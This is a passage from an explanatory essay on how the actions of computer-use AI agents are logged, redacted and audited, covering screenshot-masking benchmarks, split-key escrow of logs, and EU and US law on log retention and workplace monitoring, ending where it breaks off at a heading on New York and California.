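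The recorder runs only in tabs that the agent opened, so it never captures the bank statement or the friend's message if they are in the user's own tabs. It also masks any field that a website marks as a password field. The replay leaves out anything a site draws on a canvas. Some online spreadsheets display their cells this way, so an investigator might have to look for a missing number in the screenshots.

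BrowserOS promises "No telemetry" on its audit trail page but contradicts this on its privacy page, where it says that the browser sends anonymous usage data by default, such as its version and which AI tools connect to it. The data contains no page content, and users can turn it off.

Docker Sandboxes, which isolate agents on developers' machines, can also keep their log locally. The software checks each request an agent makes against the organisation's rules and writes the decision to a file. Docker produces these records only for signed-in users whose organisation has a paid licence and enforces a policy, so private individuals get no audit log. The machine's owner is usually an employer.

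Docker's *Audit logging*, an earlier version of the documentation, said that the records stayed on the machine and that Docker collected none. Docker has since added cloud storage that keeps records for 90 days. According to *Configure audit delivery*, this is now on by default, except for organisations that used the local log before cloud storage was added. An administrator can turn it off, and Docker records who changed the setting. An employee who read the old page could easily believe that the records are still only on the laptop.

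### What local storage protects against

With a local log, the provider's staff can't browse the user's history and a breach at the provider doesn't expose it. A thief has to attack each laptop separately instead of one archive of millions of sessions.

Storing the log on the owner's machine protects only the log. If the model runs in the cloud, every screenshot it needs goes to the model's provider and falls under that provider's retention rules. BrowserOS tells its users that the prompts their agents send are handled this way. To keep private content from the provider, the owner would have to run the model locally or mask the screenshots before they are sent.

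Storing the log locally doesn't protect it from malware on the laptop either. BrowserOS's server accepts requests only from the same machine, which keeps out other computers on the network, but malware running as the user can copy the folder directly. A laptop thief can read the log too, unless the user has encrypted the disk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete log a high-value target because it may contain the full task, the agent's reasoning and personal data the agent retrieved.

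The owner can also edit the log. BrowserOS tells users to delete a session by deleting its files, which is good for privacy. But a user who had typed the €164 could delete the session the same way, or change the amount in the database with a free editor. A hash chain anchored outside the laptop would reveal such changes without sending any of the log's content off the laptop.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes another remedy, in which each service the agent contacts signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The expense site would sign a receipt for €164 at 10:02, and neither the user nor the agent could forge a different one. The scheme works only with services that agree to issue receipts, and a receipt wouldn't show where the agent got the figure.

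### Masking private details

Redaction software has to find the private parts of a picture before it can cover them. Louis Beaumont's *ScreenLeak* (May 2026) presents a benchmark of how well current tools do this. Beaumont (no connection to the Kevin Beaumont who tested Recall) founded screenpipe, a program that, according to Y Combinator's *screenpipe* page, records what people do, see and hear on their computers. According to its page, the benchmark is not a vendor pitch, but screenpipe has since linked to it to advertise its own redaction model.

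In the first of ScreenLeak's three tests, a tool has to find every private detail in short pieces of screen text, such as window titles. The best general models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, found them all in 88 to 91% of cases. Commercial redaction tools from Google and Microsoft did so in only 35 to 38%.

The second test uses 221 synthetic screenshots of programs such as Slack and Outlook, 190 of which contain private details. The tool has to draw a box around each detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the general models, boxing every detail in 4.2% of the screenshots. These models could usually read the text but put the box in the wrong place. A small detector that Beaumont had trained for this task boxed every detail in 95.3% of the screenshots, and it takes about 0.3 seconds per screenshot on an ordinary laptop.

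In the third test, a model worked through a simulated task with private details on the screen and then summarised what it had found. GPT-5.5 kept every private detail out of its summary in 64% of 25 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 20%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that replacing screenshots with a model's summary is a poor way to redact them.

If 1,000 screenshots contain private details and the detector fully covers 95.3% of them, then 1,000 × (1 − 0.953) = 47 still expose something. Given Beaumont's margin of error, the number could be anywhere from 25 to 88. An agent that takes 800 screenshots a day would reach 1,000 on its second day. Many screenshots show nearly the same screen. If a bank statement appears in 40 of them and the detector misses it in one, masking the other 39 does little to protect it.

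Even the figure of 47 is probably too optimistic for real screens, because the detector was trained on pictures from the same generator that made the test pictures, with the same templates and pools of names. Beaumont expects its lead over the general models to be smaller on real captures. screenpipe warns users of its demo that the software may miss details on unusual or low-quality screens.

Independent researchers have mostly found worse results, though they measured different things.

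| Test | What the tool found | Left among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenLeak, specialised detector | Everything in 95.3% of screenshots | 47 screenshots |
| ScreenLeak, best general model | Everything in 4.2% of screenshots | 958 screenshots |
| LeakageBench, best systems | All critical details on 3.2% of pages | 968 pages |
| GUIGuard-Bench, PC screens, average of eight models | 13.5% of private items | 865 items |

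*LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested redaction on 500 pages of business documents such as invoices and emails. It counted a page as unsafe if a tool missed even one critical detail, such as a name, an address or a customer number. The pages average nearly nine of these details. A tool that found each one 95% of the time would find all nine on a page only 0.95^9 = 63% of the time, leaving about 370 of every 1,000 such pages unsafe. The test is strict, because it also counts a redaction box as a miss if it is much too large, even though the box would hide the text.

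*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to an actual agent log because it uses 4,080 screenshots from real agent runs. On PC screens, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private 63.3% of the time, but found few of the individual private items. On Android phones, they found 52.9% of the items. PC screens are denser, and several private items are often visible at once.

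All these tests used models that the leading companies have since replaced, and newer models may draw better boxes. Small specialised detectors look more promising. In *WebPII*, Nathan Zhao (2026) trained one on synthetic pictures of shopping sites and tested it on Amazon layouts it hadn't seen. It scored 0.753, compared with 0.357 for the best method that reads the text first, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines finding details with placing the boxes. It took 20 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary processor.

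### When to mask, and what to leave

Even a perfect detector finds only what someone has defined as private. One trained to find names and account numbers would miss a sentence about the friend's illness. Recall's filter has the same gap. Covering the names on the bank statement may not be enough either. Zhao cites a study in which four card transactions, each with only a shop and a date, were enough to identify 90% of 1.1 million people. Zhao's detector therefore covers order details and totals as well as names. On the expense form, such a detector might well mask the €164, the one thing the employer needs to see.

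If the software masks the bank statement before sending the screenshot to the model, the agent can't mistakenly copy €164 from the statement, and the masked screenshot is an accurate record of what the agent saw. The agent can still make that mistake if the software masks the statement only in the stored log, and the investigator then can't see where the figure came from.

Shen and colleagues built a system of this second kind for phones. It works out what the current task requires and hides everything else in the screenshot before it leaves the device. In their seeded test, it cut leakage from 0.766 for raw screenshots to 0.268, and the agent still did well at its tasks. In a broader test, though, the agent completed fewer tasks.

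One reason for such losses is that agents click less accurately when parts of the screen are hidden. When Wang and colleagues put black boxes over the private parts of Android screens, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's clicks that hit the right target fell from 98% to 78%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 97% to 71%. An agent that misses more often needs more retries and may do damage by clicking the wrong thing.

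### Writing down the action instead of the picture

Instead of removing things from a picture, the software can record each action as a text entry, such as "10:02, agent clicked Submit in the expenses app". This is called structured logging. A screen agent's software receives only the coordinates of a click, such as (512, 742), so it has to look up which button was there. In a browser it can get the button's name from the page's code, and on the desktop it can often get it from the text that programs provide for screen readers. It could also have the model name the button, but then the entry is only the agent's own account of what it did.

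| Question | Structured entry | Screenshot just before the click |
|---|---|---|
| When was it? | Yes | From the file's time |
| Did the agent or the user click? | Yes, if the software marks the agent's input | No |
| What amount was in the form? | No | Yes |
| Was the bank statement in view? | No | Yes |
| Did the site accept the claim? | No | No |
| What was the friend's message about? | No | Yes, if it was on the screen |

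The entry already shows who submitted the form. A second one, "agent typed 164.00 in Amount", would show who entered the figure, and neither reveals anything about the friend. A picture is needed only to show why the agent chose €164.

Docker's log is a real example of structured logging. Its records include the time, the user's email address, the machine's name, the destination and the rule that applied, according to Docker's *record reference*. They never contain prompts, the agent's output or the values it passed to a tool. If the organisation checks individual web requests, the log would show the claim as data sent to the expense site at 10:02, along with the page's path. An employer could still use these records to see when somebody works.

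A structured record can also mislead. A sample record in Docker's documentation lists a request as "blocked" by a rule, but the enforcement mode is "audit", so Docker only logged the decision and let the request through. An investigator who read only the decision would wrongly conclude that the agent never reached the site.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a way to leave details out of a log and still prove them later. A company sorts the fields of each action into three groups. The software logs harmless fields unchanged, makes identifying ones less specific, and omits the rest. For an expense claim, it might keep the category "hotel", shorten the hotel's email address to its domain, and drop the user's note to the finance department. Before removing anything, the software computes a fingerprint of the complete claim. In a dispute, the user can produce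 the complete claim, and finance can check it against the fingerprint.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) similarly stores the name of the tool and only a hash of what the agent passed to it. Oswal's formula includes no salt, so the amount could be guessed. Reducing a field is also easy to get wrong. Oswal reports that the first version of one rule kept the identifier it was supposed to remove. The system runs only in a few private pilots.

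### Two keys out of three

If screenshots are sometimes necessary, the owner can encrypt them, but whoever holds the key then decides who reads them. Oswal points out that the party under audit often holds the key to an audit log. To avoid giving any one party that power, the laptop can encrypt the record and split the key into three shares, one each for the owner, the employer or vendor, and an independent body. Opening the record requires any two of the shares.

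The method is old. Spark's *Key Escrow*, a glossary entry, dates it to Shamir's Secret Sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the key K is 500. The laptop picks a random number, say 321, and computes each share as

f(x) = K + 321x, keeping the remainder after division by 997.

The user gets f(1) = 821, the employer f(2) = 145 and the independent body f(3) = 466. The user and the employer recover the key by computing 2 × 821 − 145 = 1,497, which leaves a remainder of 500 when divided by 997. The employer and the independent body compute 3 × 145 − 2 × 466 = −497, and adding 997 gives 500. The user's 821 alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a random number that would have produced 821. Real keys, unlike the one in this example, are far too large to guess.

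In the expense claim, the laptop would encrypt the screenshots at the end of the task, hand out the shares of the key and erase the key itself. The list of actions would remain readable. Three weeks later, the employer asks about the €164. If the user agrees, they open the screenshots together and find the bank statement beside the form. If the user refuses, the employer can't open the screenshots alone and has to convince the independent body that it has a good reason. If the employer refuses because the screenshots would clear the user, the user and the independent body can open them without the employer.

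The employer or the independent body needs a copy of the encrypted file, because otherwise the user could delete it. Each screenshot needs its own key, so that opening the picture of the form doesn't also open the one with the friend's message. If the employer owns the laptop, the owner's share has to go to the employee, because otherwise the employer would have two shares and could open everything.

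For agent logs, this is still a proposal with no known deployment. *TRUST* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which each part of an agent's trace has its own key, auditors get keys only for the parts they check, and several parties must cooperate to release the keys. Split keys are already widely used for digital signatures. *SplitForge PW01*, a submission to NIST, describes the method behind the Smart-ID service and a way for two parties to decrypt a message together.

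The nearest real system splits knowledge of who owns an agent between two agencies, but it doesn't cover logs. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, a Chinese national identity service planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows people's verified identities, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Identifying an agent's owner requires both. The paper, some of whose authors work for organisations that run the service, acknowledges that the separation is institutional and that a state able to compel both agencies can defeat it.

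Lost keys are the most practical objection. If each party has a 10% chance of losing its share over the years, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. That is lower than the 10% risk with a single key, but a company that keeps thousands of records would still lose some of them.

Pressure on the user is harder to deal with. An employer can make consent a condition of paying the claim or of keeping the job, which gives it two shares without involving the independent body. The rules could require the independent body to take part every time, but then its refusal, or the loss of its share, would keep the record closed.

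The choice of that body is therefore the weakest point of the scheme. A firm that the employer pays may favor the employer to keep its business. The employee might trust a works council or a union more, but the employer might trust it less. A private person at home has no obvious candidate. The American government's Clipper chip proposal of the 1990s had the same weakness. It split each encryption key in two, but according to Spark, the holders were to be NIST and the US Treasury, both part of the same government.

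I would not go to this trouble over €24. It makes more sense where an employer has a strong reason to keep screenshots that employees have good reason to fear.

### Whether owners can read their own logs

A log on a user's laptop is of little use to them if they can't understand it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build audit interfaces where end users can inspect what an agent did for them. BrowserOS's replay is an interface of this kind. Docker's local files, which record each event as a line of code-like text, are meant for security software.

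Peng and Li interviewed 16 people and found that users wanted a record afterwards. They designed an interface called AgentTrace and tested it with 12 other people. It shows a timeline of the task, the files and services the agent touched, the permissions it used, the reason for each step, and the changes that remain. The participants had all used AI chatbots or similar tools, but their experience with computer-use agents varied.

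Each participant examined three tasks: getting a Python project to run, installing an add-on, and automating a local service. They saw each task both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simple text log, and the researchers varied the order. The participants then answered factual questions, picked out risky actions, and said what they would check or undo.

| Measure | Summary and text log | AgentTrace |
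|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Plan for cleaning up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

When participants saw only the summary, they often understood that the task had succeeded but missed other changes the agent had made, such as opening a network port. The improvement is large for such a small group, but the people who designed the interface also wrote the questions, and several questions closely matched its views. Participants also saw the same tasks twice, so some may have remembered answers from the first time, although varying the order should have spread that advantage across both versions.

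AgentTrace was a mock-up with prepared data, so the study doesn't show that ordinary agent software records enough to produce the same views. This matters most for the view that explains why the agent took each step, which some participants also found hard to follow. In the expense claim, that view would have to connect the €164 with the bank statement, which it could do only if the software had recorded that the statement was on the screen.

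## European law on keeping logs and limiting them

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits what organisations may record about people and how long they may keep it. An agent's log of an expense claim could fall under both laws, one or neither, depending on how the maker presents the agent, what the employer uses it for and whose laptop it runs on.

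### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act, an AI system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, which for Cowork is Anthropic. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. An employer that built its own expense agent on a Claude model could be both.

The logging duties cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system may be creating a risk, follow its performance after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked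 the result.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, so an employer that used a Copilot Studio agent for high-risk work would have to extend the seven-day default. These duties cover only logs under the party's own control, so a provider that has promised zero data retention and holds no logs has nothing to keep. Both rules apply unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

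The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's other duties. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. Article 26(7), which sets this rule, doesn't mention the system's logs, so employees would have to learn about them from the notice the GDPR requires. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. Under the Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, so an overpayment of €24 would not count.

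A private person who uses an agent for personal purposes isn't a deployer and has none of these duties. An employee who uses one to file a work expense from a private laptop is harder to classify. If the employer told its staff to use the agent, the employer would arguably be the deployer, but it wouldn't control a log on the employee's own disk, so it would have no log to keep.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

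None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

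If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, so some agents may stay outside the rules for longer. Computer-use agents get new models several times a year, and a new model might well count as a significant change, but the amended rule leaves this unclear. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

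The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, to order a company to retain all the data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which describes Cowork and OpenAI's agents. The Office could therefore order Anthropic to keep records it would otherwise delete. Employers that use such agents remain under national supervision.

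### Which agents count as high-risk

An agent's ability to operate a computer doesn't make it high-risk. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for bodies that certify high-risk systems, but the list only describes types of technology. For office work, an agent's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

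Makers of general agents intend them for almost any use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

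The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out a contrary argument that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by deciding what it is for. The Act's definition supports the Commission's reading better because it refers to the provider's intention. But the Commission's reading has the odd result that an employer that used a general agent only for expense claims could still have to keep six months of logs, because Article 26(6) has no exception for harmless uses of a high-risk system.

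An agent sold specifically for expense claims would probably be outside the rules. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of workplace systems inside and outside the rules, and the table applies those examples to agents and their logs.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sold only for filing expense claims | Probably not | The Commission excludes a similar tool for planning business travel |
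| Agent that ranks job applicants | Yes | It affects who gets the job |
| Software that checks an agent's log for errors and alerts the employee in charge | Probably not | The Commission excludes a parcel tracker that works this way |
| Software that rates employees from their agents' logs | Yes | It monitors and evaluates workers' performance |
| General agent with no consistent exclusions | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Its intended purpose includes high-risk uses |

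The same log can thus appear in two rows, depending on what the employer's software does with it. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, such as scheduling job interviews, but Faegre Drinker, another law firm, notes that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. An employer can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. For example, an employer that used a general agent to rate staff, even though the agent's maker had ruled out high-risk uses, would take on the provider's duties, including building in logging.

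### The GDPR at home

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household" activities. Its preamble gives letters and address books as examples, and the log of an agent that books a family holiday seems similar. The user can keep every screenshot, including one that shows a friend's message about an illness, and the friend has no right under the GDPR to have it deleted.

The Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly. After attacks on his house, Czech homeowner František Ryneš put up a camera that also filmed the public footpath outside. The footage helped the police identify two suspects, but in 2014 the Court held that filming a public space was not purely household activity. An agent's log stays inside the home, so the judgment probably doesn't apply to it. The expense claim raises a different problem because, according to the preamble, household activity has no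 connection with professional activity. A log of work done for an employer may therefore lose the exemption even on a private laptop, although a regulator is unlikely to pursue an employee for keeping one.

The exemption applies only to the user. Companies that supply the tools for household activities remain under the GDPR, so the friend could ask OpenAI or Anthropic to erase its copy of the screenshot. But the friend would have to know about the agent and tell the company whose account to search and when the message appeared, because a provider doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify the people in its screenshots.

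### The GDPR on a company laptop

An employer that decides to log an agent on its own laptops is the controller under the GDPR, and has to justify what it records about the employee and anyone else whose information appears on the screen.

An employer first needs a legal basis for keeping the log. Consent is a weak basis at work, because an employee who fears the consequences of refusing hasn't agreed freely. Most employers would rely on their legitimate interests, which requires that the interest is real, that the record is necessary to serve it, and that people's rights don't outweigh it. Checking how €164 got onto a form is a real interest. Once the AI Act's duties apply, an employer with a high-risk agent can also rely on its legal obligation to keep logs, though only for what that obligation requires.

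The friend's message needs more than this, because the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. One exception covers data needed for legal claims. It might justify keeping the message in a lawsuit about the illness, but probably not in a dispute about a hotel bill. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole block. A screenshot is such a block, though the case concerned Meta's tracking of people across websites, and a court might treat a message that pops up by accident more leniently. Still, the judgment gives employers a strong reason to keep the agent on a separate desktop where friends' messages don't appear.

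Under purpose limitation, an organisation must say why it collects data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. If the employer has told staff that it logs agents to find errors and break-ins, it can open the log to investigate the hotel claim. It would have trouble justifying using the log to rank employees by how long they take to approve their agent's actions. This rule is the main legal protection against a transcript kept for security being used in a performance review, although the employee may never learn that it was.

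Data minimisation requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The word "adequate" helps the investigator, since a log that can't show what the agent did is inadequate for its purpose. For the expense claim, it is easy to justify keeping the amount the agent typed and a picture of the completed form. Pictures of the whole desktop every few seconds are harder to justify if the software could have captured only the form. Keeping the bank statement is easier to justify than keeping the desktop pictures but harder than keeping the form, because the statement's relevance becomes clear only afterwards.

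Storage limitation sets no fixed number of days, so the employer has to choose a period that fits the purpose, such as the time in which finance normally queries a claim, and then delete the data. Keeping the full text of every session for six years, the default for Cowork, would be hard to defend if the employer's only reason was to correct expenses, and keeping it forever would be even harder to defend.

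The friend and the employee can both ask the employer to erase their data. The employer can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Once the dispute over the €164 begins, the employer could reasonably keep the picture of the form, but it would have no such reason to keep the friend's message. If the message is in the same picture, masking it would be a better way to meet the friend's request than destroying the picture's encryption key, which would also erase the evidence.

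Two other rights could help an employee whom the log would clear. The employee can demand a copy of their personal data, which the employer normally has to provide within a month, with other people's details protected where necessary. A log that expires after seven days could be gone by then, but the employee can also require the employer to keep data it no longer needs if the employee needs it for a legal claim. An employee accused of inflating a claim should therefore ask for preservation straight away and then for the copy. Neither right helps if the employer has already deleted the log or lies about having it.

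An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment states in writing what data the employer will collect, why it needs the data and how it will limit the harm. Regular screenshots of employees' screens would very probably require one. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must use the provider's documentation for this assessment, so an employer could reasonably expect its agent's maker to explain what the logs contain.

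### The CNIL's decisions

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has applied these rules to screenshots of employees' computers. On 19 December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that employees had complained in 2022 about cameras on the premises and software on their computers. The software recorded inactivity when someone didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time of 3 to 15 minutes. It also tracked websites and programs and regularly took screenshots, according to PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025). Two cameras continuously recorded video and sound in areas where staff worked and took breaks.

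The CNIL based its reasoning about the software on data minimisation. Hogan Lovells explains that the company had classified websites as productive or unproductive and counted the time employees spent on them. The CNIL found that this, together with the screenshots, led to almost permanent surveillance. Botchorichvili notes in *France* that the company couldn't justify this surveillance by pointing out that its employees worked from home.

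The company said in its defence that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told employees about the software orally, according to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*. Arthur Cox (2025) gives a longer period for the software, from September 2021 to October 2022. The provisions that Enforcement Tracker lists for the case also cover legal basis, information for employees, security and impact assessment. An employer that switched on detailed agent logs after only mentioning them at a staff meeting could face legal problems under several of the same provisions.

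The decision doesn't make every screenshot of a work computer unlawful. The company was measuring its employees' productivity, while an agent log is kept to check the agent, and the fine also covered the company's cameras. But the effect on an employee can be similar if the agent works on the employee's own desktop. An agent that takes 800 screenshots in an eight-hour day captures the screen every 36 seconds on average, which gives the employer a close record of the employee's day, whatever the log's purpose. The comparison with the property company largely fails if the agent has its own desktop.

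The CNIL has also objected to how long an employer kept data. In January 2024 it announced a €32 million fine for Amazon's French warehouse business over a system that timed employees' work through their scanners. Insurance Journal (2024) quotes the CNIL's view that it was excessive to keep all the data and statistics for all permanent and temporary staff for 31 days. Amazon disagreed with the decision and reserved the right to appeal.

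Secret monitoring is harder to defend. In September 2025 the CNIL fined the Paris department store Samaritaine €100,000 for five cameras disguised as smoke detectors, installed after a rise in thefts. According to datenschutz notizen, the CNIL referred to *López Ribalda v Spain*, a 2019 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights that allows hidden cameras only in exceptional circumstances. Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) explains that the store couldn't show that its system was temporary and proportionate. An employer that secretly turned on content logging for one employee's agent because it suspected fraud would face the same objections.

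### Private messages and works councils

The European Court of Human Rights had already considered a case about an employer that read private messages on a work account. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week and confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

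In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights decided by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect an employee's private life. The national courts hadn't checked whether his employer had warned him in advance that it might read the content of his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The Court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts now have to consider whether the employer warned the employee, how much it monitored and for how long, its reasons, whether it had less intrusive alternatives, the consequences for the employee and the safeguards.

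The judgment distinguishes between monitoring the flow of messages and reading their content, and an employer needs stronger reasons to read the content. Similarly, a log entry showing that the agent used a browser at 10:02 is closer to flow, while a screenshot or transcript is content. A company rule against private use of the laptop would therefore not entitle the employer to read the friend's message. Bărbulescu's case was also simpler in one respect, because he wrote the messages himself, while the employee in the expense claim only received one.

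In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives an elected works council a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance, so the council can intervene before the employer turns a system on. Germany's Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An agent log that contains employees' names and the times of their prompts clearly qualifies. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, and the employer may not go ahead in the meantime.

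A works council's right to approve such a tool depends on whether the employer can access the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts. OpenAI held the records and the employer could not access them, so the tool put no monitoring pressure on staff. The company would probably have needed the council's agreement for a business plan with centrally stored transcripts. By the same reasoning, the right does not cover a log that stays on an employee's private laptop.

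A works council could negotiate many of the protections that employees lack elsewhere, such as a ban on using logs for appraisals, a rule that two people must be present when someone opens a screenshot, and a copy for the employee concerned. The Court of Justice held in December 2024 that a workplace agreement on employee data must still meet the GDPR's general requirements, and that national courts can review whether it does. Staff representatives have a weaker role in France, where employers must consult them about monitoring but don't need their consent. Many small firms have no works council.

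### Whether the duties conflict

The AI Act's requirement to keep logs for six months conflicts little, in law, with the CNIL's finding that 31 days was excessive. The Act leaves the GDPR intact, and data protection law overrides its retention periods. The CNIL objected to detailed data about every worker's performance, which the AI Act doesn't require anyone to collect. In practice, how far the two laws conflict depends on what goes into the log.

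A high-risk agent that takes 800 steps a day would produce 100,000 text entries in six months (about 125 working days), or 100,000 screenshots if it saved one at each step.

There is a good argument that the text entries are enough. Article 12 refers to recording "events", and an entry such as "10:02, agent typed 164.00 in Amount" records one. The appliedAI Institute notes in a guide for engineers that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. When lawmakers wanted the input itself logged, as with biometric identification, they said so, and even then they required only inputs that led to a match. It would be odd to require an office agent to keep every image it processes when a face-recognition system doesn't have to. Data minimisation also favours the text entries wherever they serve the purpose equally well.

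Article 12 can also support an argument for more detailed logs. It requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a record that the agent clicked at (512, 742) provides very little. The appliedAI guide lists identifying the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour as one use of logs, and a screen agent's main inputs are screenshots. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody really exercised. In the expense claim, such a log might show that the employee clicked "approve" but not whether the form was visible at the time.

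The first argument is the better reading of current law, provided that each log entry names the field or button and records whether the agent or the user acted. The second argument is right about investigations, because even a well-made event log may not show why the agent made a mistake. The cause hardly matters for a hotel bill, but if an agent rejected a job applicant after misreading a CV, the cause could decide whether the employer had discriminated. A regulator might fairly conclude that a log without the CV was not "appropriate to the intended purpose".

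Designers also have to be careful about what they call a log. Article 26(6) covers the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, so if its maker includes screenshots in them, the employer arguably has to keep the screenshots for six months. The exception for data protection law would often allow earlier deletion, but the employer would have to justify relying on it. If the maker stores the screenshots separately and links them to the logged events by a fingerprint, the employer can more easily set separate retention periods for the screenshots and the events.

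An employer could then keep the events for six months and one picture of each completed form for 30 days, and keep both for longer if there is a dispute. The picture would still be available when finance queried the hotel claim after three weeks. One cropped picture per claim is far less than the data Amazon held on every worker, and the CNIL would have less reason to object to it. The record would never have included the friend's message, but it would also lack the bank statement.

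## American law: employers, courts and police

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. A federal wiretap law from 1986 limits what private employers may record, and some states add further duties. Courts can order people and companies to hand over relevant records, so whoever keeps an agent's log can't promise that nobody else will read it.

### What federal law lets an employer record

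The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) forbids intentionally intercepting wire, oral or electronic communications (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023). Penalties include up to five years in prison, fines of up to $500,000 for an organisation, and damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

The Act defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. The log entry "10:02, agent clicked Submit" contains no one's message, so the Act hardly affects it. A screenshot of the friend's message about an illness might fall under the Act.

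Employers mostly rely on consent to monitor communications. The federal Act, as reproduced by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lets a private party intercept a communication if one of the people communicating has agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is a crime or another legal wrong. An employee who signs a monitoring policy normally gives that consent, so the employer doesn't need to ask the other person in the conversation. European regulators, by contrast, doubt that an employee can freely agree to monitoring.

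There are also two business exceptions. One covers telephone equipment that a company uses in the ordinary course of its business. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that this exception let an employer listen to a personal call only until it was clear that the call was personal. Screenshot software does not stop when a message turns out to be personal, and it probably does not count as telephone equipment. The other exception lets the provider of a communications service monitor messages when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's property. An employer with its own email system may qualify, but the friend's message probably came through someone else's service. Consent is therefore a safer basis than either exception.

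Federal appeals courts have also generally held that interception must happen while a message is in transit, so a picture of a message that has already arrived may fall outside the ban. But in *Luis v. Zang* (2016), an appeals court let a man proceed with his suit against the maker of a monitoring program called WebWatcher, though it did not decide whether he should win. A husband had installed the program on a computer his wife used, and it allegedly captured the man's messages to her almost as they were sent. The man was in much the same position as the friend in the expense claim.

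Once a log is on the employer's own server, federal law does little to stop the employer from reading it, but it does restrict using the log to get into other accounts. For example, if a transcript contained the password to an employee's private email, an employer that logged in with it would probably violate the Stored Communications Act, the part of ECPA that protects messages held by a provider.

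### Notice in New York, rights in California

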